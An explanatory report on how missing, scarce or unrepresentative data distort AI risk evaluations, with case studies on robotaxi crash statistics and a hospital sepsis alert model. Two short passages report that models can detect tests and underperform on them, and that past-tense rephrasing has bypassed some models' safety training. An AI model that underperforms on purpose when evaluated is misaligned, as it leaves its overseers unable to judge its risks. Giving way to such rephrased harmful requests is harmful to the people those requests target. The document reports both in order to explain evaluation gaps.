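# How missing and unrepresentative data distort risk evaluations of AI systems

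## How a risk rating is made and where data can be missing

An AI risk evaluation assesses what harm an AI system could do and how likely that harm is. Developers evaluate their own models before release. Regulators, hospitals, government institutes and academic researchers evaluate systems they may want to buy, use or restrict. The result is a risk rating that people act on, usually a word such as "low" or a statement that the system stays below some threshold.

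A rating of "low risk" can rest on ten years of accident records or on one afternoon of testing, and the rating alone doesn't show which. The evidence may be scarce, come from the wrong setting, or leave out some of the people the system will affect. Sometimes a company has the evidence but doesn't share it. Any of these problems can make the rating wrong even though it looks complete.

### From hazard to decision

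Suppose a pharmacy company wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chatbot might state a wrong dose. That possibility is a hazard, meaning a source of danger, and it exists even if nobody is ever harmed. Risk also includes the likelihood that the hazard will cause injury or loss. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small risk to someone crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth.

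The company needs evidence to get from the hazard to the risk, so its staff put 500 questions to the chatbot and pharmacists check the answers. If they find no wrong doses, the estimated failure rate is zero in 500. The company rates the risk by comparing this estimate with a criterion it fixed beforehand, and the rating determines whether the chatbot goes live. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how risk management standards divide the work in much the same way: an organisation identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and severity, evaluates the result against its criteria and then decides on release. Data can go missing at any of these steps. If nobody considers that the chatbot might overlook a dangerous combination of two drugs, nobody writes a test for it, and the company can complete every later step without that data.

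Other things could also go wrong besides a wrong dose. For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s has a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets, {(s, p, x)}. They objected to reducing the set to probability times consequence. Multiplying the two makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to one certain death, though few people would treat them alike.

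The risk profile of an AI system is the set of all harms the system could cause, with the likelihood and severity of each for different groups and uses. It is incomplete when it has a coverage gap, meaning a harm, group, setting or level of difficulty for which the evaluation has little or no data. A gap is visible if the scenario is listed without a probability, and invisible if the scenario was never listed.

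Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 estimate of nuclear accident risks for the US government, objected that any list of scenarios is finite and could leave out accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from whatever evidence there is, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. They also argued that an incomplete list is not enough reason to reject a reactor, because the alternatives have unlisted scenarios too. That is fair, but the gaps may differ in size, since a technology with a long record usually has a smaller "other" category than a new one.

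*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, concludes that an estimate covering only some of the scenarios works as a lower bound on the total risk. Such an estimate can help to compare safeguards or pick out the most dangerous pathway, but it is a poor basis for declaring the total risk acceptable, which is what a "low" rating does.

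### Experimental, historical and expert evidence

Jackson and colleagues sort the data that can go into a risk estimate into experimental, historical and expert.

Experimental evidence comes from tests, which include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and studies with human participants. Testers can run these before anyone gets hurt, under conditions they control. Tests are a good way to establish that a capability or a fault exists. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks much weaker as a measure of how often the capability would do damage in practice, or how much damage it would do, because both depend on who uses the system, for what purpose and against what defences.

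Historical evidence includes accident reports, incident databases and usage logs. It concerns harm that really happened, which a benchmark can only imitate, but it comes late and is incomplete. Developers have reasons to publicise successes over failures, estimates of the damage from one event can differ widely between sources, and incident records often lack detail on what the AI system contributed. Turning a count of incidents into a rate also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which they occurred. Jackson and colleagues note that measuring how much AI adds to cyberattacks requires a baseline of attacks without AI, and such attacks become harder to find as attackers adopt the tools.

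Evaluators must rely on specialists' judgement for events that have never happened and that no one could responsibly stage. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists, has a history in nuclear safety and terrorism studies. It takes a lot of time, it is open to the usual mental biases, and few people know both AI and a field such as virology well enough to take part. Experts also form their views from tests and incidents, and Jackson and colleagues note that they struggle to give informed answers where those are lacking. Expert evidence is therefore least reliable where evaluators most need it. If ten specialists have all read the same two studies, their combined estimate is closer to two pieces of evidence than to ten.

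### Too little data

The chatbot that gave 500 clean answers has some true failure rate, and the rate in any limited sample will differ from it by chance. This difference is called sampling error. When a test finds no failures, a simple calculation can show how large the true rate could still be.

Let the chatbot fail on a fraction p of questions, and let the test questions be independent of one another. The chance that one answer is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers in a row are sound is (1 − p)^n. As p rises, a clean run becomes less and less likely. Take 5% as the point at which it would be too surprising to believe:

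(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials show no failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. (A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions.) Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in 1983, and doctors have long used it to interpret drug trials without side effects. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a system used a million times a day. The actual rate may be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out 0.3%.

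Now suppose the pharmacy company rates a chatbot "low risk" if 500 tests show no failure, and suppose the chatbot in fact gives a wrong dose on 0.2% of questions. It passes with probability 0.998^500, or about 37%. So in more than one case out of three the company launches, in good faith and with its procedure correctly followed, a chatbot that will give 2,000 wrong doses for every million questions. Longer tests make the lucky pass rarer:

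| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95%) | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 14% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.2% |

Repeating the test until the chatbot passes removes the protection. If a company tests this same chatbot on up to three new sets of 500 questions and requires only one clean set, it will approve the chatbot about 75% of the time.

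A clean result can still be informative. Kaur calculates how much a run of 520 prompts with no failures should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the run cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, and both start out equally likely, the run lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%. A test large enough for common failures can therefore be nearly useless for rare ones. Deaths on the road are much rarer still, so the sample for them has to be enormous.

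The real sample is smaller than it looks for two reasons. First, test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one variant will tend to handle the others. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and even a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, a set of prompts carries about as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% its size. The 500 questions are then equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones. Second, a language model picks its words partly at random, so a single answer is only one of those it might give to a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, under 20 different settings of this randomness and took the majority outcome as the truth. A single answer agreed with it for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers per prompt raised agreement to 95%.

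### The wrong data

Sampling error shrinks as independent data accumulate. Bias from unrepresentative data, meaning test data that differ systematically from the conditions of use, does not.

Suppose the pharmacy's staff wrote all the test questions in full sentences, with the drug's name spelled correctly. Half the customers write that way too, and the chatbot fails on 0.1% of their questions. The other half type fragments, misspell the drug or leave out that the patient is a child, and the chatbot fails on 5% of theirs. The true failure rate in use is the average of the two, 2.55%. If the staff write 100,000 questions in their own style, they will find about 100 failures and report a rate of 0.1%, with a confidence interval from 0.08% to 0.12%. The true rate is about 25 times higher, despite the narrow interval. A random sample of 500 real customer questions would have turned up about 13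 failures, enough to expose the problem.

In principle, the error has no upper limit. Kaur's general argument is that if all of a system's failures lie in a region of questions that the test almost never covers but users ask about almost all the time, the system can have a clean test result and still nearly always fail in use. To infer performance in use from a test result, an evaluator needs a further assumption about how test and use are related, which evaluators seldom state.

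Kaur checked how plausible such an assumption is for two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, by comparing them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. As Kaur acknowledges, this is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the designers meant to imitate attackers, who do not write like ordinary customers. Judging how well the prompts represent misuse would require comparing them with a large body of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

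The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts prepared with advisers from over 30 countries, defines the "evaluation gap" as the problem that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk." The report gives several causes. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts. Models can also score well but behave badly in use. In one study the report cites, models that developers had adjusted to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed much the same. Testers also cannot foresee every use. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to bypass some models' safety training.

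The gap can raise or lower a rating. Bengio and colleagues observe that benchmarks often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so a dangerous skill measured by such a benchmark will look more dangerous than it is. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can underperform when tested, which makes a dangerous skill look less dangerous than it is. Correcting a rating therefore requires knowing what kind of gap is present.

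### How a gap gets into the rating

A shortage of data does no harm to a rating as long as the people who use the rating can see the shortage. Usually they lose sight of it as results are passed on, most simply when someone reports an estimate without its uncertainty. "No failures in 500 tests, so probably below 0.6%" becomes "no failures", and then "0%". Since a failure rate can't be lower than zero, this simplification always makes the system look safer. In a review of nine public safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Without the number of trials, a reader cannot even apply the rule of three.

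Evaluators may also mistake a blank for evidence of no risk. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that it is high or low. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers who pool trial results, tells them to check how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long, before accepting that a treatment caused none. The share of people who answered matters as well. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where no respondent reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered, burglary there is at least rare, but if 10% answered, one can be much less sure, and the conclusion depends a good deal on why the others did not answer.

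An average can hide a high failure rate in one group even when the evaluator has data on that group. Suppose the pharmacy asks 950 questions in English and finds no errors, then asks 50 in Spanish and finds five errors. The overall failure rate is 0.5%, which would satisfy a limit of 1%, but the rate for Spanish speakers is 10%. An evaluator who reports only the average can also get a better rating by collecting less data on the people at greatest risk. If the company had asked no questions in Spanish, the overall failure rate would have been zero.

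The rating may also be based on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe directly. The proxy is typically a score on a test of dangerous abilities. Ziosi and colleagues find that leading AI companies mostly use thresholds on such abilities to decide whether a risk is acceptable. But as Jackson and colleagues insist, an ability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself. Harm also requires a person who wants to cause it and a target with weak defences. A high score can overstate the danger if defences are strong, and a low score can understate it if the testers gave the model fewer attempts or poorer tools than a determined user would have.

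A guess can also be mistaken for a fact as it passes from one document to the next. A pharmacist, asked how many customers would take a wrong dose without checking it, says "perhaps one in ten". An analyst types 0.1 into a spreadsheet. The next document cites the spreadsheet's result to two decimal places and omits the "perhaps". The true figure could be higher or lower. Jackson and colleagues warn that where data are poor, small changes in such assumptions can change the outcome a great deal, and that a more detailed model may only give a false sense of accuracy. When a formula multiplies several guesses together, their errors multiply as well.

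### Deciding before the evidence is in

Collecting more data before deciding can fill gaps, but the delay also carries risks, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is less sharp for harms from AI-generated media, for which the evidence is already solid, according to Bengio and colleagues, than for risks from future abilities, for which it consists largely of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

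One response is a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the estimate and the limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave one because tests may not bring out a model's full abilities, the model may later be improved, and users may defeat its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' own thresholds often lack one.

Kaur calculates how much evidence a regulator should require based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a regulator might think that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially think the model's failure rate is equally likely to be a given value or half that value. If the higher value is 1%, the regulator should require 915 independent tests with no failures before approving the model. The requirement rises to 9,204 tests at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest of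 the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

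## Self-driving cars: too few miles to measure deaths

Self-driving cars were among the first AI systems for which anyone worked out how much testing a safety claim would need. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive at least hundreds of millions of miles to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. One company's cars have now driven about that minimum distance, but at the time Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles on their own, with 11 crashes and no deaths.

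### The 2016 calculation

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

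This is the easiest version of the test, and a fleet only slightly better than human drivers will usually fail it. If its death rate is 20% below the human one, it can expect 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, and the chance that it has none is about 9%. To prove a modest improvement, the company has to drive much further, count the deaths and compare the two rates. Kalra and Paddock give the distance as

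n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

where h is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's. The number 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of declaring a fleet safer when it is only as safe as human drivers. The number 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising a fleet that really is safer. For a 20% improvement the formula gives 11.3 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so a smaller improvement is far harder to prove: at 5% the distance is 215 billion miles.

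Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would be enough. The formula is unreliable when deaths are this few, so this figure comes from an exact count. Improvements are also easier to show for more common events. A fleet needs 161 million miles to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries and 65 million to show the same reduction in reported crashes.

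### What 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the counts implied by Waymo's published figures. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's own count but treat the human rate as exact.

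| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

For these three outcomes, sampling error can no longer explain the difference. Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

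An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar result with a different method. It examined 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and counted 64 crashes serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

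The smaller subsets of that study show how uncertain crash rates are when they are based on too few miles. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

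Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to measure their death rate well. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is double the national figure of 1.09, partly because the local figure counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly would have had none about one time in three.

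Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to about six. To show at 95% confidence that it is less deadly than human drivers, a fleet could then have no more than one fatal crash. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have one or none only about 20% of the time. Data from this many miles could therefore reveal a very large reduction in deaths but would probably miss a moderate one. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

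With numbers this small, one event can change the result a lot. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault, so a death like this would count in Waymo's total.

### The human side of the comparison

The human crash rate is also uncertain, and it doesn't become more certain as Waymo drives further. The main difficulty is that companies have to report minor crashes that private drivers often don't. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 any physical contact could count, including a scraped undercarriage. Private drivers generally have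 to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report it even then. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Comparing the raw counts therefore makes the automated fleet look more dangerous than it is.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports. They started with 1,692 records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736 they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, had the car carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They answered "yes"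 or "maybe" for only 22%. This judgement matters more to the result than sampling error does, as the counts for Waymo's driverless cars show:

| Waymo incidents counted as crashes | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents kept in the study | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.3 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

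The published result uses the middle row. Including the doubtful cases works against Waymo, so the choice is a cautious one.

Waymo handles the problem differently, by concentrating on injuries and airbag deployments, which are harder to overlook, and raising the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is about 1.47 times the reported one. Too large a correction would make Waymo look safer than it is, but even with no correction its injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate. The company doesn't adjust the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because it has no estimate of how many such crashes go unreported. If any are missing, the comparison makes Waymo look less safe than it is.

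Location can matter even more. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison and weights the human crash rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. This gives a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban region including Oakland, found 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that gap. If Waymo used the regional rate, multiplied by the same 1.47 to correct for unreported crashes, its estimated reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco would shrink from 90% to about 64%. The regional rate is probably too low for the city's busy streets and so would understate the reduction, but errors in Waymo's weighting could overstate it. In Phoenix the two benchmarks are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference.

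Neither study could adjust for time of day, because nobody has suitable data on how much people drive at each hour. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared, 41% of Waymo's and 27% of human drivers' happened in the dark. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo drives more at that time than people do, the comparison understates its advantage.

Empty cars, by contrast, lower Waymo's injury rate without making it a better driver. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This is unlikely to explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they deployed fell by the same 82%.

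A simpler mistake is to compare a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with the national rate of crashes instead of the rate of crashed vehicles. When two cars collide, national statistics often count one crash, although both cars have been in a crash. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet with the lower number makes it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

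The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The study doesn't compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, for whom separate mileage figures are hard to obtain.

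### Operators with few miles or hidden reports

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin has a far shorter record. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, nearly all of them with a safety monitor in the car. By Tesla's own figure, human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean three or four crashes over that distance. Another estimate, which Fortune attributes to NHTSA, is one crash every 500,000 miles, which would mean 1.6 crashes. Tesla's rate was therefore about four times the human rate on the first benchmark and nearly nine times on the second.

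Fourteen crashes are too many for chance alone to explain the difference, but differences in what counts as a crash might explain it. If only 22% of Tesla's incidents were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, about three would remain, which is consistent with either benchmark. The real share is probably higher, because NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold before these crashes. Outsiders could have settled this by reading the crash descriptions, but Electrek (2026) reported in March that Tesla had withheld all of them as confidential business information.

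Tesla released the descriptions in May. According to Electrek, they covered 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor present. Researchers can now judge how serious each crash was, but the record probably makes the software look safer than it would be alone, because a monitor's job is to prevent crashes. By March 2026 Tesla was running only one car at a time without a monitor, in a small part of Austin.

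Those 800,000 miles are too few to show whether the cars are deadly or safe. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 375 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 300 times the human rate.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies report only their crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage nobody can say which had the higher crash rate. They recommend that NHTSA require companies to report mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised operation, and forbid them to redact entire crash descriptions. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the driverless cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the reporting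 system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### When the software changes

All these calculations treat a fleet as a single driver that never changes, but companies keep updating their software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND calculation assumes the system and how it is used stay the same. On a strict reading of that assumption, the count of miles has to restart after every update.

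Measuring deaths is less hopeless than it was in 2016 because Waymo's fleet now accumulates miles much faster. Quartz (2026) put its total at over 220 million miles through March, so it drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, it would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles on one software version. A version used for one month would cover about 17 million miles and have around 11 injury crashes at the current rate. If an update doubled that rate, the company would probably notice. If it doubled the rate of serious injuries, the expected number for the month would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, which is too small a difference to detect.

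Waymo pools data from all its versions, arguing that the newest ones contribute most of the miles and that researchers have long done the same with automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. Some evidence suggests that performance carries over from one version to the next. Studies published in 2017, 2024 and 2026 found crash rates 64%, 55% and 68% below those of human drivers, though they used different methods. But pooling can hide a bad update. If one version drove 5% of the miles and had three times the usual injury rate, the overall rate would rise by only 10%.

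Simulation lets a company test new software before anyone rides in it. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because software that doesn't speed or drink will not start many of the crashes that people do. The simulations also cover only situations that human drivers got into, and a self-driving car can create new ones. In 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her. A test built from ordinary human crashes could easily have omitted that situation and made the car look safer than it was.

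Less serious crashes can also serve as a proxy for deaths. In Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers, about one injury crash in 70 was fatal. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its 183 injury crashes would imply two or three fatal ones instead of the expected six. The ratio may well be lower for Waymo, since its reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general. This larger reduction is the best available evidence that Waymo also reduces deaths, although it rests on three serious crashes. The proxy could miss a rare fault that kills people without first causing a series of minor injuries.

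The way the cars are used is also changing. Waymo's comparison covers city streets in places with little snow, and the company says it still has too few freeway miles to analyse. Safety on freeways and in snowy cities has to be measured separately, because a low injury rate on the streets of Phoenix is weak evidence about collisions at 65 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock expected such uncertainty to remain even with better testing methods. They recommended pilot programmes and safety rules that regulators would review on a schedule and change as evidence came in.

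## A hospital sepsis alert: test data from the wrong setting

A hospital that adopts a prediction model often has only test results from other hospitals, whose patients and records can differ from its own. Epic Systems includes one such model in its electronic health record software. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives.

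*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the original version works. Epic fitted a statistical formula to records from three health care organisations. Every 20 minutes the formula turns the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. The University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

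A hospital has to weigh two risks before it switches the alerts on. The model may miss a patient with sepsis, which is dangerous if staff rely on the alerts. It may also raise false alarms, which take up time, lead to unneeded antibiotics and make staff more likely to ignore later alerts. Hospitals that did no testing of their own had to judge both risks from the accuracy figures Epic gave them.

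### The first independent test

Epic's main figure was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent external validation of the model, meaning a test on data from a different place or population from the one it was developed on. They tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported an AUC of 0.63. The 95% confidence interval was only 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between this result and Epic's.

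Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and 6,128 of these were false alarms. The alerts were still somewhat informative, since sepsis occurred in 12% of the stays with an alert and 5.4% of those without one.

Many of the 843 correct alerts were of little use, because doctors gave antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 concerned patients who did not get them promptly, or one for every 38 alerts overall. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* described this result as the model finding 7% of the sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics. But the 7% is 183 divided by all 2,552 sepsis cases, including those treated in time. The model must have found a higher share of the patients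 treated late, so this error makes it look worse than it was.

### Why Epic's figure did not carry over

One reason is that hospitals treat different patients. A later study covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. The University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, so it is harder to tell which of them have it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern within one health system for a newer version of the model. Its AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and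 0.76 in intensive care. A figure from a hospital with many mild emergency cases will therefore overstate how well the model predicts sepsis at a specialist centre.

Hospitals also differ in how quickly they get a blood count into the record, and the newer version gives no reliable score in the first hour without one. For this reason, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

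Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. The researchers used clinical criteria from two US health agencies, while Epic relied on billing codes and treatment. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not meaningful to patients. If doctors never recognise a case of sepsis, nobody bills for it, so a test based on billing codes counts the patient as not having sepsis and doesn't record an error when the model misses the case too.

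The choice of sepsis definition alone can change the AUC a lot. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions, any of which a developer could honestly use, to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same scores. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance.

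The most serious problem is that the model's inputs can reflect what doctors already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and a test for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and may start antibiotics. The original model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score rises once the order is in the patient's record, and the doctor gets an alert about a risk she has already acted on. In a test on old records, this alert looks like a successful prediction.

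Kamran and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the original model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They first counted every prediction up to discharge. They then counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally only those also made before the first order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
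|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria for sepsis were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital can look excellent or useless, depending on the measure. In the last row, 5% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients in the study, so an alert was worthless by that measure. That row matters most to a hospital, because doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the criteria were met in 85% of sepsis cases.

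Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, so any model will do worse. To separate this effect from that of copying the doctors, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs and age. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The drop for Epic's model was larger, which fits the explanation that it relied on the doctors, but the lack of early data probably accounts for a good part of it.

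### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic objected that the 2021 study had used a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold. According to the statement Jercich quotes, a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give attending doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. But Michigan actually used a threshold of 6. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases, and it could not have changed the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is true, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 alerts.

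Epic's stronger objection was that the researchers had not tuned the model to their own patients. Two of its clinicians wrote in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that predictive models need such tuning to work properly, and that Epic gives every customer a tool for checking the sepsis model locally. This is a fair defence of the product, but it also means that a hospital could not use the published AUC to predict how well the model would work on its own patients.

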